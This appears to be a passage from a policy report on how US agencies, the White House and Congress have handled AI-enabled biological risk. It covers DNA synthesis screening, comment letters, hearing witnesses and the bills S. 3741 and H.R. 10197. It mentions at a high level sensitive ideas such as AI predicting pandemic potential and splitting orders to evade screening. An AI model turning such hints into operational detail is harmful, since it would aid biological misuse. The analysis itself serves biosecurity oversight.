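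They asked NIST to cover biological design tools in a companion guide to its AI risk management framework. They also wanted standards specific to these tools, perhaps with a different danger threshold for each type of model. For example, a model that could predict a virus's pandemic potential from its genetic sequence might spare an attacker many laboratory experiments. Developers would test each model with its safeguards in place, and again after further training had removed them. If only the second version was dangerous, the developer might have to keep the weights private. A government agency could then host the model and check who was using it.

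In the companion guide, published in July 2024, NIST briefly noted that biological design tools might extend people's design abilities beyond what chatbots could offer. This passage came after the SecureBio letter and matches its first request. However, Biden had already ordered officials to study AI models trained on biological data, so NIST probably would have considered them without the letter. The letter's more unusual request was for thresholds for different types of biological model, and the guide set none.

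In February 2024 another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked about the risks and benefits of AI models with openly published weights. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) took the view that the inquiry might cover "broad" biological design tools as well as the most capable chatbots. This mattered to protein designers because many publish their models' weights.

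In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models but not restrict them for the time being. This was a good result for designers who wanted to keep publishing, but there is no sign that they helped bring it about. Technology companies and open-source software developers had much more at stake, and many had argued for the same thing.

### What changed between the two drafts of NIST's misuse guidance?

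Of the four notices, NIST AI 800-1 is the best example of a text that changed after people commented on it. The Johns Hopkins Center had asked for a section on biological models, and the second draft included a new Appendix D on chemical and biological misuse.

The timing and subject fit, so the Center may well have influenced the text. But the institute was already working on biological misuse and could have written the appendix without the Center's letter.

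EBRC (2025) told the institute that the new appendix was a reasonable and thorough framework for identifying, assessing and reducing these risks. Its only suggested change was to the appendix's table of tasks on which a model might help someone cause harm. EBRC wanted NIST to add a way of testing for each type of task, or to point out where no test existed.

EBRC was more concerned about which models the guidance covered. NIST had written it mainly for companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. EBRC warned that the models posing the largest threat might not count as foundation models, and gave specialised biological design tools as an example. It thought chemical and biological models should have their own report.

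The Johns Hopkins Center had told NTIA that broad biological tools might count as foundation models. The two views are compatible, since a large genome model that can do many things is very different from a small program that designs protein sequences. But a developer whose model fell between the two would have struggled to tell whether the guidance applied. EBRC addressed the subject six months later in the report by Rivera and Mackelprang.

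Appendix D was therefore a substantive addition, but it had limited importance for protein designers because the guidance was voluntary and the appendix mostly concerned other people's models.

### Who wrote about biology for the AI Action Plan?

President Trump ordered an AI Action Plan in January 2025, and the White House took comments until 15 March, receiving 10,068. The Institute for Progress used AI to extract the recommendations in them into a searchable database. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that about 93% of the comments came from individuals, and that around 95% of those concerned AI and copyright. The institute found 4,784 recommendations in the 721 comments from organisations. It sorted these into 20 topics and described eight in detail, which did not include biosecurity.

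The number of comments on a subject was a poor predictor of its prominence in the plan. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, compared 755 comments from organisations with the finished document. IAPP's *AI in every home* reports that the White House left out copyright, although nearly all individual commenters had raised it. By contrast, biosecurity has its own section.

At least three organisations sent detailed advice on biology. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) wrote *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and Carter and Teran wrote *Public Comment* for NTI. EBRC (2025) drew on two of its working groups and other interested members. Its letter put DNA screening first but was mostly about research funding, data, computing power and training.

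Other scientific bodies had different priorities. FASEB (2025), a federation of biology societies, announced that its comments covered regulation, scientific integrity, data protection and the workforce. It did not mention biosecurity in the announcement. IFP found that universities as a group wrote more about basic science and infrastructure than other organisations did.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the AI companies that replied, according to Just Security. IFP found that developers of the most advanced models tended to write about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and to avoid discussing evidence about risks. Anthropic was a partial exception, asking the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to test powerful models for national security risks, including biological ones.

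### How closely does the plan match the requests?

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The table compares its biology provisions with the letters of March 2025.

| Measure | Who asked for it in March 2025 | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Make research funding depend on buying DNA from suppliers that screen | Hopkins and colleagues, Carter and Teran and EBRC, who all wanted to keep the 2024 framework | Included, for all institutions with federal money for scientific research |
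| Check suppliers' screening instead of relying on their word | EBRC | Included, as "enforcement mechanisms" |
| Share information to catch suspicious DNA customers | EBRC asked for a broader body to share security information | Included, for DNA suppliers only |
| Test AI models for biological and other security risks | All three, and Anthropic | Included, with CAISI working alongside security agencies and research institutions |
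| Promote screening in other countries | Carter and Teran | Included as an aim, with no agency in charge |
| Set danger thresholds for advanced biological design tools | EBRC | Absent |
| Research safeguards for biological AI models | Carter and Teran | Absent from the biosecurity section |
| Label AI-generated DNA sequences so that people can trace their origin | EBRC | Absent |
| Update the screening rules every two years | Carter and Teran | Absent |
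| Sequence the genomes of living things on federal land | None of the three | Included, as an idea to explore |

Five of the nine measures that the organisations requested appear in the plan in some form, but some may have come from Trump's order of 5 May rather than from the comments. That order, issued after the comments closed and before the plan, directed OSTP to make suppliers' screening "verifiable". Melissa Hopkins, the lead author of the Johns Hopkins letter, later acknowledged that the plan's funding and enforcement terms mirrored the order (Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*).

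The March letters may have influenced the May order instead. OSTP received the comments, and seven weeks before Trump signed the order, EBRC had asked for a way to verify suppliers' performance. But calls for compulsory screening were already decades old, as CSET pointed out in 2023, and the weakness of letting suppliers certify themselves was fairly obvious from the 2024 framework.

The three organisations did not get quite what they wanted on screening either. All three asked the administration to keep the existing framework, and two suggested ways to strengthen it. Trump instead ordered a replacement, and a long wait followed.

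The provision on testing AI models also had earlier sources. In June 2025 the Commerce Department had announced that CAISI would evaluate AI systems for security risks. Hopkins noted that the plan was consistent with that announcement, and that a national security memorandum on AI contained a similar provision. Perhaps the most plausible effect of the three letters, and Anthropic's, is that they helped persuade the new administration to keep a testing body at all. The letters came before the June decision, and officials could easily have abolished an institute that Biden had created, although nobody has published evidence that they were planning to.

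EBRC has a better claim to credit for the idea of sharing information. It wanted a partnership in which biotechnology organisations could report threats and coordinate safeguards, modelled on the centres other industries use to share security warnings. The White House asked OSTP to bring companies and officials together to design something similar for DNA suppliers. But EBRC wanted the Commerce or Defense Department to take charge, and it was most concerned about risks from AI models. The White House wanted to stop fraudulent or malicious customers, which was closer to the purpose of the clearinghouse for suspicious DNA orders that George Church had proposed in 2004.

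### What happened to the requests about biological models?

The biosecurity section omitted the requests that would have affected protein designers most directly. EBRC had asked NIST to set thresholds for harmful abilities in the most advanced biological design tools and to develop pre-release tests for them. Carter and Teran wanted research on safeguards, followed by trials with developers of biological models. The White House instead wrote about "frontier AI systems", most of which are general-purpose language models.

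Hopkins argued afterwards that CAISI should also evaluate a very small number of biological models. The main example was Evo 2, released in February 2025. Training it took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 20 times Biden's old reporting threshold for biological models but far below his threshold for general ones. Hopkins wanted CAISI to consider a model's training data and range of abilities as well as its size, then offer the developer a voluntary evaluation.

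The White House also said little about how screening companies should recognise AI-designed sequences, beyond a general call for better tools. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* praised the plan for treating biosecurity as essential, but warned that fixed lists of regulated sequences were increasingly inadequate. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues describe, respondents said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Protein designers could have helped by submitting data that most policy organisations couldn't, such as which altered proteins still worked in the laboratory.

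The plan's proposal to sequence life on federal land is much more likely to have come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology than from the public comments. In April 2025, after the comment period had closed, the commission recommended that Congress fund the sequencing of organisms on public lands. EBRC had asked in its letter for new biological data for training AI, but had proposed nothing so specific. Hopkins was wary of the idea because the government might collect data on dangerous pathogens and then make it available to everyone, including adversaries.

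Some of the agreement between the letters and the plan may also have come from commenters adjusting their requests to the new administration. In December 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center wanted risky biological models reviewed before development and release. By March 2025 Hopkins and colleagues agreed that it was "advisable to avoid excessive regulations", and none of their four main requests was for a compulsory review. They also presented biosecurity as good for business, pointing out that American DNA companies that screened orders were market leaders. Requests chosen because officials might accept them are more likely to succeed.

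IAPP noted that the plan had no legal force of its own. Requirements for laboratories would not change until OSTP wrote the screening policy that Trump had ordered in May.

### Who advised OSTP on the new screening policy?

OSTP does not appear to have opened a public docket for the replacement of its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). The 2024 framework had invited emails, but warned that not everyone who wrote would get a response. In 2025, outsiders could see only the advice that its senders chose to publish.

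One of these senders, the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, submitted *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025) on 9 July, two weeks before the Action Plan came out. The group wanted independent organisations to audit DNA suppliers and test them with orders for dangerous sequences. It also proposed a shared database to help catch buyers who split a dangerous sequence among several companies. Manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers would have to build machines that send records of what they print to a monitoring system.

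Weathers also made a request that closely matches the plan. Trump's May order applied to funders of life science research, and Weathers wanted OSTP to extend it to other fields, such as industrial biotechnology. Two weeks later the White House called for screening at "all institutions receiving Federal funding for scientific research". Weathers and the White House also both rejected relying on suppliers' own assurances.

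This resemblance is closer than any found in the main requests of the March letters, but officials had probably almost finished the plan by 9 July. They may also have written "scientific research" because it was shorter, not to extend the rule. The group could have made the same argument to officials earlier in private, which would make its influence more plausible, but no published record shows whether it did.

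EBRC also published a letter to OSTP about the screening parts of the May order. Melissa Hopkins used the guide to the Action Plan to propose a database much like the one Weathers wanted. NIST would choose an independent body to run it, so that DNA companies could report suspicious orders without seeing one another's customers. Hopkins thought Congress would probably have to pay for it. Weathers suggested using encryption to keep customers hidden from other companies, and also wanted Congress to provide money. If OSTP ever set up such a database, neither Hopkins nor Weathers could show from the text alone that it was their idea.

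Weathers gave more attention than most to AI-designed sequences. The memo recommended prizes, and advance promises to buy successful products, to encourage companies to develop software that recognises what a protein does even when it looks unfamiliar. The Rosetta Commons researchers had suggested competitions for this in their reply to NIST seven months earlier. Weathers may have got the idea elsewhere, since government agencies often use prizes, and the memo linked it to earlier remarks by OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios. Either way, OSTP now had the suggestion in a memo about the policy it was writing, whereas the designers' letter to NIST had not been about that policy.

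OSTP missed its August 2025 deadline for replacing the framework, and in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still could not determine whether it had done so. The delay gave anyone with access to the office many more months to argue for changes. DNA companies, which knew most about what the rules would cost, had good reason to use that time but little reason to publish what they said.

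## Who testifies to Congress about AI and biology?

Congressional hearings are easier to study than any private requests DNA companies made to OSTP about the new screening policy, because committees name their witnesses and usually publish the written testimony. The table lists ten hearings from 2023 to 2026 on AI and biology, or on biotechnology and biosecurity more broadly. For September 2023 and July 2026, it lists one relevant witness rather than the whole panel.

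| Date | Committee and subject | Witnesses (employer; field) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee: AI regulation | Dario Amodei (Anthropic; general-purpose AI), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal; AI), Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley; AI) |
| 19 September 2023 | Senate Homeland Security subcommittee: advanced technologies | Jeff Alstott (RAND; technology and security policy) |
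| 18 October 2023 | House coronavirus subcommittee: biosafety and biosecurity | Jaime Yassif (NTI; biosecurity), Gerald Parker (Texas A&M University; veterinary medicine and biodefence) |
| 7 March 2024 | House China committee: the bioeconomy | Jason Kelly (Ginkgo Bioworks; synthetic biology), Tara O'Toole (In-Q-Tel; biodefence), Charles Clancy (MITRE; security technology) |
| 11 July 2024 | Senate Homeland Security committee: high-risk virus research | Gerald Parker (as above), Carrie Wolinetz (Lewis-Burke Associates; science policy), Robert Redfield (former CDC director; virology), Kevin Esvelt (Massachusetts Institute of Technology; genetic engineering and biosecurity) |
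| 5 June 2025 | House Science subcommittees: biotechnology | Drew Endy (Stanford University; synthetic biology), Deborah Gracio (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory; national security), Stephen Techtmann (Michigan Technological University; microbiology), Kelvin Lee (National Institute for Innovation in Manufacturing Biopharmaceuticals; drug manufacturing) |
| 17 December 2025 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee: AI and biology | Jassi Pannu (Johns Hopkins University; medicine and biosecurity), James Diggans (Twist Bioscience; DNA screening), Fiona Havers (formerly CDC; disease surveillance), Matthew McKnight (Ginkgo Bioworks; biosecurity) |
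| 21 July 2026 | Senate Commerce subcommittee: science and standards | Drew Endy (as above) |
| 4 August 2026 | Senate Finance subcommittee: biotechnology in health care | Alan Palkowitz (Indiana Biosciences Research Institute; drug discovery), Michelle Rozo (National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology; biotechnology policy), Vera Luther (Dartmouth Health; infectious disease), Kevin Outterson (Boston University; law) |
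| 16 September 2026 | House Science subcommittee: biotechnology and biosecurity | Anemone Franz (American Enterprise Institute; public policy), Joshua Hodges (Hoover Institution; public policy), Gigi Gronvall (Johns Hopkins University; biosecurity) |

### How many of the witnesses build biological AI models?

None of the 27 people in the table builds biological AI models as their main work, though a generous count would include two executives at Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers organisms for customers in medicine, farming and industry. Kelly (2024), its chief executive, told the House China committee about the importance of biological data and generative AI. Ginkgo had announced a plan with Google Cloud the previous summer to build large AI models using its biological data. McKnight, who runs the company's biosecurity business, described machine-learning tools for analysing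 DNA, not designing it. They search DNA samples for pathogens and estimate whether someone has engineered them.

Diggans is a computational biologist who has worked on algorithms for judging the intent behind orders for short pieces of DNA, according to GESDA's *James Diggans*. He also co-wrote the Microsoft-led study of AI-redesigned proteins. The study's first author, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, was due to join him on a public panel in October 2025, according to MacKenzie's *Virtual Panel*, an announcement for Americans for Responsible Innovation. Congress held its hearing on AI and biology seven weeks later and heard from the DNA company but not from Microsoft.

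Endy is the bench scientist whom committees have invited most often, but he mostly talked about subjects other than AI. Kuo (2025) reported in *House Hearing Explores the Future of Biotech* that in June 2025 Endy described a leaf as a self-assembling solar panel and explained how synthetic biology builds on breeding and genetic engineering. A year later, in *Measures for Victory*, Endy (2026) warned senators that China was overtaking the United States and asked Congress to move about 10% of applied biotechnology funding into basic science and tools. He also proposed twelve measures of national progress, including who is best at building DNA and how many Americans love biotechnology, but none concerned the misuse of AI.

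Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known warning. He told senators in July 2023 that AI could already supply some of the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon, though unreliably, and might be able to supply all of them within two to three years. He was extrapolating from Anthropic's own tests, and the company published only a summary of them. He was talking about general-purpose models, and the senators would have learned very little from that panel about the software that protein designers use.

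### What happened at the December 2025 hearing?

Only one of the ten hearings was specifically about AI and biology. The oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held it on 17 December 2025, with Pannu and McKnight among the witnesses. The Congressional Hearing Database's *Congressional Witnesses* lists Diggans and Havers between Pannu and McKnight, so they were almost certainly the other two witnesses.

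Pannu (2025), in *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*, argued that chatbots and biological AI models create different dangers. A chatbot might increase the number of people who could carry out an attack. A biological model might help a skilled person make something worse than existing pathogens, such as an influenza virus that escapes vaccines. Pannu acknowledged that current biological models have significant limitations, but thought policymakers had neglected them. She asked Congress for five things:

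- **Biological AI models:** give CAISI the authority to decide which small group of models poses a danger to society, and have it review the definition at least every six months.
- **Chatbots, AI agents and laboratory robots:** give CAISI the resources to track their benefits and risks for biology.
- **Biological data:** tell OSTP to write rules for access to the most sensitive datasets.
- **Laboratory safety:** make sure the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which was revising its biosafety rules, covered organisms and toxins designed with AI.
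- **DNA synthesis:** require all suppliers and equipment makers to screen, with a single agency in charge.

Pannu wanted CAISI to develop ways of evaluating models both before development and before release. Of her requests, designers would have noticed this one most. It resembled the safety tests proposed in her 2024 *Science* article. The developer of a model that could design working viruses of many kinds might have to keep its code or weights private. She argued that clear standards would give researchers more confidence to pursue ambitious projects.

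Pannu's less familiar request, on laboratory safety, was for NIH to specify when a human biosafety expert must examine a genetic design produced by a generative model. NIH's guidelines assume that a scientist chooses each genetic change deliberately, which lets a reviewer judge how dangerous the result might be. But a generative model can draw on anything in its training data, so the scientist may not know which features of the design matter. Researchers had already made working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, from complete genomes written by AI.

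With no protein designers on the panel, Pannu also described their views to Congress. She said the research community supported universal screening, and cited the more than 150 signatories of the March 2024 pledge. They had promised to buy DNA only from companies that screen, which is not quite the same as asking Congress to make every company screen. Her interpretation was reasonable, since Baker and Church had called for universal screening. But a designer on the panel could have said whether colleagues wanted a law, and responded to her criticism that developers often release models without basic safety assessments.

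The excerpts in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* show witnesses with different priorities but no open disagreement. McKnight emphasised detection, saying the tools used to design new proteins could also help interpret a sample and work out what an unfamiliar sequence does. His company sells this kind of monitoring and had just announced a $47 million federal contract for an automated laboratory. Pannu put more weight on preventing misuse, though her testimony also recommended using AI for disease surveillance. Congress could both fund McKnight's monitoring and pass Pannu's rules.

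The main disagreement was between the parties. Clarke (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* how Congress could address future AI threats while Republicans ignored present health crises. She spent most of the statement on measles, vaccines and staff cuts under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Her colleague Pallone (2025), in a statement with the same title, discussed health insurance. Havers, who had resigned from the CDC that June over vaccine policy, was more relevant to the Democrats' concerns than to the hearing's stated topic. Similarly, Kuo reported that Zoe Lofgren used her opening statement at the June biotechnology hearing to attack the administration's cuts to science.

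The House Energy and Commerce Committee chose three questions to publish, all from Republicans. Dan Crenshaw asked how AI could help identify biosecurity risks. Russ Fulcher asked which parts of Trump's May 2025 order would stop the threats and what else Congress should do. Diana Harshbarger asked about early warning signs of misuse. The questions were sensible, but none required a protein designer to answer. Other members may have asked about testing or restricting biological models, the subjects designers and biosecurity specialists disagree about most.

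### How do committees choose witnesses?

The chair of a committee chooses a hearing's topic, and the majority party's staff choose most of the witnesses. The minority can usually invite at least one. Staff are often generalists with a few weeks to prepare. They need someone who can explain a technical subject in five minutes and then answer questions from politicians who may be hostile, so they have good reason to call somebody they've already met or watched testify.

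Biosecurity organisations make it easy for Congress to find them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) outlines possible hearings on the commission's recommendations and lists the relevant committees and suggested witnesses for each. In 2025, the commission's executive director, Asha George, testified about attacks on agriculture. *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's testimony for a hearing on AI in health care, mentions a forum for congressional offices that the Center founded in 2020 with members of both chambers. The forum held more than 20 sessions in three years. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a discussion on Capitol Hill where Senator Todd Young appeared with Diggans and Yassif, who are both listed as witnesses in the table.

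Many witnesses have also held government roles. In *Testimony of Jaime M. Yassif at U.S. House Hearing*, Yassif (2023) listed earlier work at the Defense Department, HHS and the funder Open Philanthropy, where she managed about $40 million in biosecurity grants. Wolinetz (2024) had been a deputy director at OSTP before joining a government relations firm. Rozo, a witness at the Senate Finance Committee's *Building a Resilient Health Care Future with Biotechnology* (2026), was vice chair of a commission that Congress had created.

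People who testify once are more likely to testify again. Parker testified in October 2023 and again nine months later. Endy addressed a federal commission on China in February 2025, the House that June and the Senate in July 2026. The same habits seem to have shaped the witness list for the September 2026 hearing. House Science Committee Democrats' *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* lists two fellows from well-known think tanks and a professor from Pannu's school at Johns Hopkins. Endy is a senior fellow at one of those think tanks, Hoover.

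Paperwork doesn't keep protein designers from testifying. On the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025), witnesses state whom they represent and whether they owe a legal duty to any organisation, which a university professor could do fairly quickly. Preparing testimony takes longer, and some designers may have turned down invitations, but committees don't normally publish refusals.

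The committees had room for both protein designers and biosecurity specialists, and designers weren't hard to find after Baker won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Still, there is a case for choosing specialists, because members mostly want to know what they should do and specialists arrive with proposals ready. A professor who can explain why a protein model behaves as it does may have no opinion on whether Commerce or HHS should enforce a screening law.

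### What happened to the witnesses' requests?

Witnesses have repeatedly asked Congress to make DNA screening compulsory. In October 2023 Yassif asked Congress to require it within two years, and suggested that federally funded institutions buy only from suppliers that screen. Biden's AI order came twelve days later, too soon for the hearing to have influenced it much, and made screening a condition of research funding only. Yassif's proposed deadline passed in October 2025, and Pannu repeated the request in December.

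Members have since introduced several bills. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) tracks one on the security of DNA synthesis, introduced on 31 August 2026. The House referred it to Energy and Commerce, whose members had heard from Pannu, Diggans and McKnight the previous December. Their testimony plausibly helped keep the subject under discussion, though this doesn't mean the idea was theirs. Three former witnesses, Diggans, McKnight and Esvelt, also signed the June 2026 open letter to Congress.

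Pannu told Fulcher that Congress could ask OSTP about its overdue policy on dangerous pathogen research. The research policy appeared in July 2026 and the screening policy in November, but nobody has shown that questions from Congress hastened either. According to the Congressional Research Service, the research policy covers AI-designed organisms that meet the definition of dangerous gain of function, which is research that makes pathogens more harmful. This partly resolves Pannu's worry about AI-designed organisms. However, Trump had ordered the policy seven months before she testified, and she had been asking for changes to NIH's separate biosafety rules.

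Congress has shown more interest in making biological data useful than in restricting it. The University of Virginia post *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* (2025) describes requirements in the annual defence bill to store data from Defense Department research in a form that AI can use. The House had passed that bill a week before the December hearing. In 2026 senators proposed that NIST set standards for AI-ready biological datasets (S. 4069). Pannu had urged Congress to advance a different proposal, a "Web of Biological Data" with tiers of access, because it would both encourage research and protect sensitive data.

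Pannu's request about biological AI models has made the least progress. Another Senate bill, S. 3952, would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and it also addresses the use of AI to develop biological and chemical threats. This overlaps with what she wanted from CAISI. But the Congressional Research Service mentions no provision in the bill for deciding which biological models are dangerous, and by mid-November 2026 Congress had passed no law creating broad powers to regulate AI.

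The committee that heard Pannu has kept working on biosecurity, mostly on more tangible problems. After a safety incident, Guthrie and Joyce (2026), in *Letter to Director Bhattacharya*, questioned NIH about the transport of pathogens and its employees' foreign travel. In October 2026 the committee publicised an investigation it had requested into surplus laboratory equipment. Federal agencies had sold export-controlled items to apparent resellers, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*. An oversight subcommittee can already investigate a lost shipment or a careless sale, but it would need new legislation to require anyone to test a protein model.

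The House Science Committee took its agenda largely from the biotechnology commission. The committee's *Babin, McCormick Seek Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* describes letters to the Department of Energy, NIH and the National Science Foundation. The chairmen asked whether the agencies had carried out the commission's recommendations and what further legal powers they needed. They also named the convergence of biotechnology and AI as a source of risk, so a later hearing could cover biological models.

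In a preview of the September 2026 hearing, Legis1 reported that members of the House biotechnology caucus considered AI-enabled gene synthesis a priority but would not push new bills before the end of the year. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

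## What did the June 2026 open letter on DNA screening change?

On 3 June 2026, a coalition of scientists, AI executives, DNA company leaders and former security officials published an open letter asking Congress to require DNA synthesis screening and recordkeeping. Six months later, Congress does not appear to have passed either requirement. The White House issued a much stricter screening policy in November, but Trump had ordered it 13 months before the letter, and it applies only to people who receive federal research money.

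The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), both think tanks, organised the letter. In the text that FAI published, the signatories asked Congress to require DNA suppliers and manufacturers of synthesis machines to check what each customer wants to make and whether the customer is legitimate. They also wanted suppliers to record orders and sequences so that investigators could trace a threat that had evaded screening, even if someone had assembled it from pieces that looked harmless separately. They called on Congress to act "this session" and suggested that states consider rules based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

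The signatories wrote that the evidence on AI's present-day biological threat was "genuinely mixed", though the trend was hard to dispute, and that the case for screening didn't depend on any particular view of AI. This let people who agree on little else sign the letter. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

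The signatories left most of the details to Congress. The letter doesn't specify how long suppliers should keep records, how short a sequence they should screen, which agency should be in charge or what the penalties should be. The signatories also didn't ask for any rules on AI models, such as safety tests before release or limits on training data. The work would fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, not on the AI companies whose chief executives signed. Some signatories supported rules on models, but the letter could include only requests that all of them accepted. Anthropic proposed duties for AI developers the same month, and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins had co-written the 2024 proposal for compulsory testing of biological models.

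### Who signed the letter?

FAI's list has 69 main signatories and 58 "additional" ones. The table groups the main signatories by the jobs they listed. A few could fit in two groups, such as Inglesby, who works on both health and security.

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI and technology | 20 | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) |
| Security, policy and civil society | 20 | Christine Wormuth (NTI), Richard Danzig (former Navy secretary), Lawrence Lessig (Harvard Law School) |
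| Life science and health | 19 | David Baker (Institute for Protein Design), Drew Endy (Stanford), Tom Inglesby (Johns Hopkins) |
| DNA synthesis, screening and laboratory services | 10 | Emily Leproust and James Diggans (Twist Bioscience), Kevin Flyangolts (Aclid) |

By a reasonable count, only three of the 69 build biological AI models. Baker is the clearest case. The other two, Hassabis and Pushmeet Kohli, signed for Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaFold as well as general-purpose AI. The additional list includes Eric Nguyen, who helped create the genome model Evo, and Jay Shendure, who leads a programme called AI BioDesign. George Church, Baker's co-author on the 2024 editorial, is on neither list.

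The coalition was also narrower in places than you would expect from the number of signatories. Seven of the ten people from the synthesis and laboratory companies worked for just two firms, Twist and Ansa Biotechnologies. At least four of the policy signatories worked for the organisers. Many of the others already had good access to Congress. Besides Diggans, Matthew McKnight and Kevin Esvelt, four more people from the 2023 to 2026 hearings signed: Amodei, Endy, Gerald Parker and Jaime Yassif.

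Ben Brooks, a signatory affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, hoped the letter would "spur progress on the Hill", according to Berkman Klein's *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). This aim was modest, and it was realistic because Congress already had a bill.

### What would the bills in Congress do?

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741 on 29 January 2026, four months before the letter. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. It would cover private buyers as well as those with federal grants. Its main provisions are:

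- **Orders:** suppliers would screen for sequences on a list that Commerce maintains. The public could suggest additions through a docket, and Commerce could add urgent ones provisionally.
- **Customers:** suppliers would verify who their customers are and whether they are legitimate. Universities with a good record could get a faster review, and clearly harmless products could be exempt.
- **Split orders:** suppliers would be able to send information about worrying orders to a shared system, to catch a buyer who divides a dangerous sequence among several companies.
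- **Checks:** auditors would test suppliers at random times, including with simulated attacks.
- **Penalties:** a court could order an individual to pay up to $500,000 and an organisation up to $750,000.
- **Updates:** Commerce would review the rules at least every two years.

The Senate bill would also have NIST do research on models that predict what a sequence does. In 2024, the Rosetta Commons researchers had asked the government to support this kind of software.

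The bill as introduced does not expressly require anyone to keep records of orders, although recordkeeping was one of the letter's two main demands. A supplier would probably need some records to pass an audit, but the bill sets no minimum period for keeping them and doesn't require anyone to keep the sequences themselves. If Congress later adds a recordkeeping requirement, the evidence that the letter changed the bill's text will be much stronger than it is now.

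S. 3741 had influential supporters before the letter existed. Senator Cotton's office listed endorsements from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, EBRC, Twist, Aclid, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces the bill partly to the commission's recommendations. EBRC represents biological engineers, so researchers had some part in the early support, but nobody has traced the idea for the bill to protein designers.

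H.R. 10197 came almost three months after the letter, on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) gives the bill's purpose as improving the security of synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests a rule for the whole market, not just grant holders. The letter may have encouraged the bill's sponsors, but House members had introduced a screening bill as early as July 2023, and it is quite normal for a Senate bill to have a House counterpart.

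Neither S. 3741 nor H.R. 10197 appears to have left committee by early December 2026. In mid-November, NTI urged the sponsors to combine the bills and aim to pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January. Congress will therefore almost certainly miss the letter's deadline of passing a law "this session."

A third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), H.R. 3029, got further. It would support work on screening standards, and House leaders listed it for the floor in July. Its sponsors had introduced it in April 2025, and two members had proposed a bill with the same title in 2024. The amended text is dated 9 June 2026, six days after the letter, but that date could be misleading as a sign of the letter's influence.

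### What does the November 2026 policy require?

The screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November (NSTM-6) applies to everyone who receives federal life-science funding, including through someone else's grant. They must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

Suppose a university laboratory with a federal grant orders a gene for a newly designed protein. Once the policy is fully in force, the supplier must verify the customer and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA or RNA) through screening software that NIST has verified. If the software flags the order, it sends a report directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

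If the laboratory prints the gene on its own benchtop machine, the machine must block the job unless a verified screener has authorised it. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This is a considerable change from the 2024 framework, which covered the sale of these machines but not each job run on them.

NIST has the largest task. It must write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test software and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers only declared that they complied. But NIST's new duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the money would arrive in time, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

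A researcher who breaks the rules can immediately lose federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's whole institution. Because compliance affects whether grant holders are entitled to payment, the government can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, with the last starting in October 2027.

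A start-up with private investors that wants the same gene can buy it from any supplier willing to sell, certified or not. Large suppliers may screen everybody because running two systems is awkward, but a firm with only private customers has little reason to pay for certification. Under the policy, agencies should encourage screening of all orders when they implement it, but according to NTI, the policy provides no way to make this happen. S. 3741 would close this gap, which is why supporters of the letter still want a law.

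### What do opponents object to?

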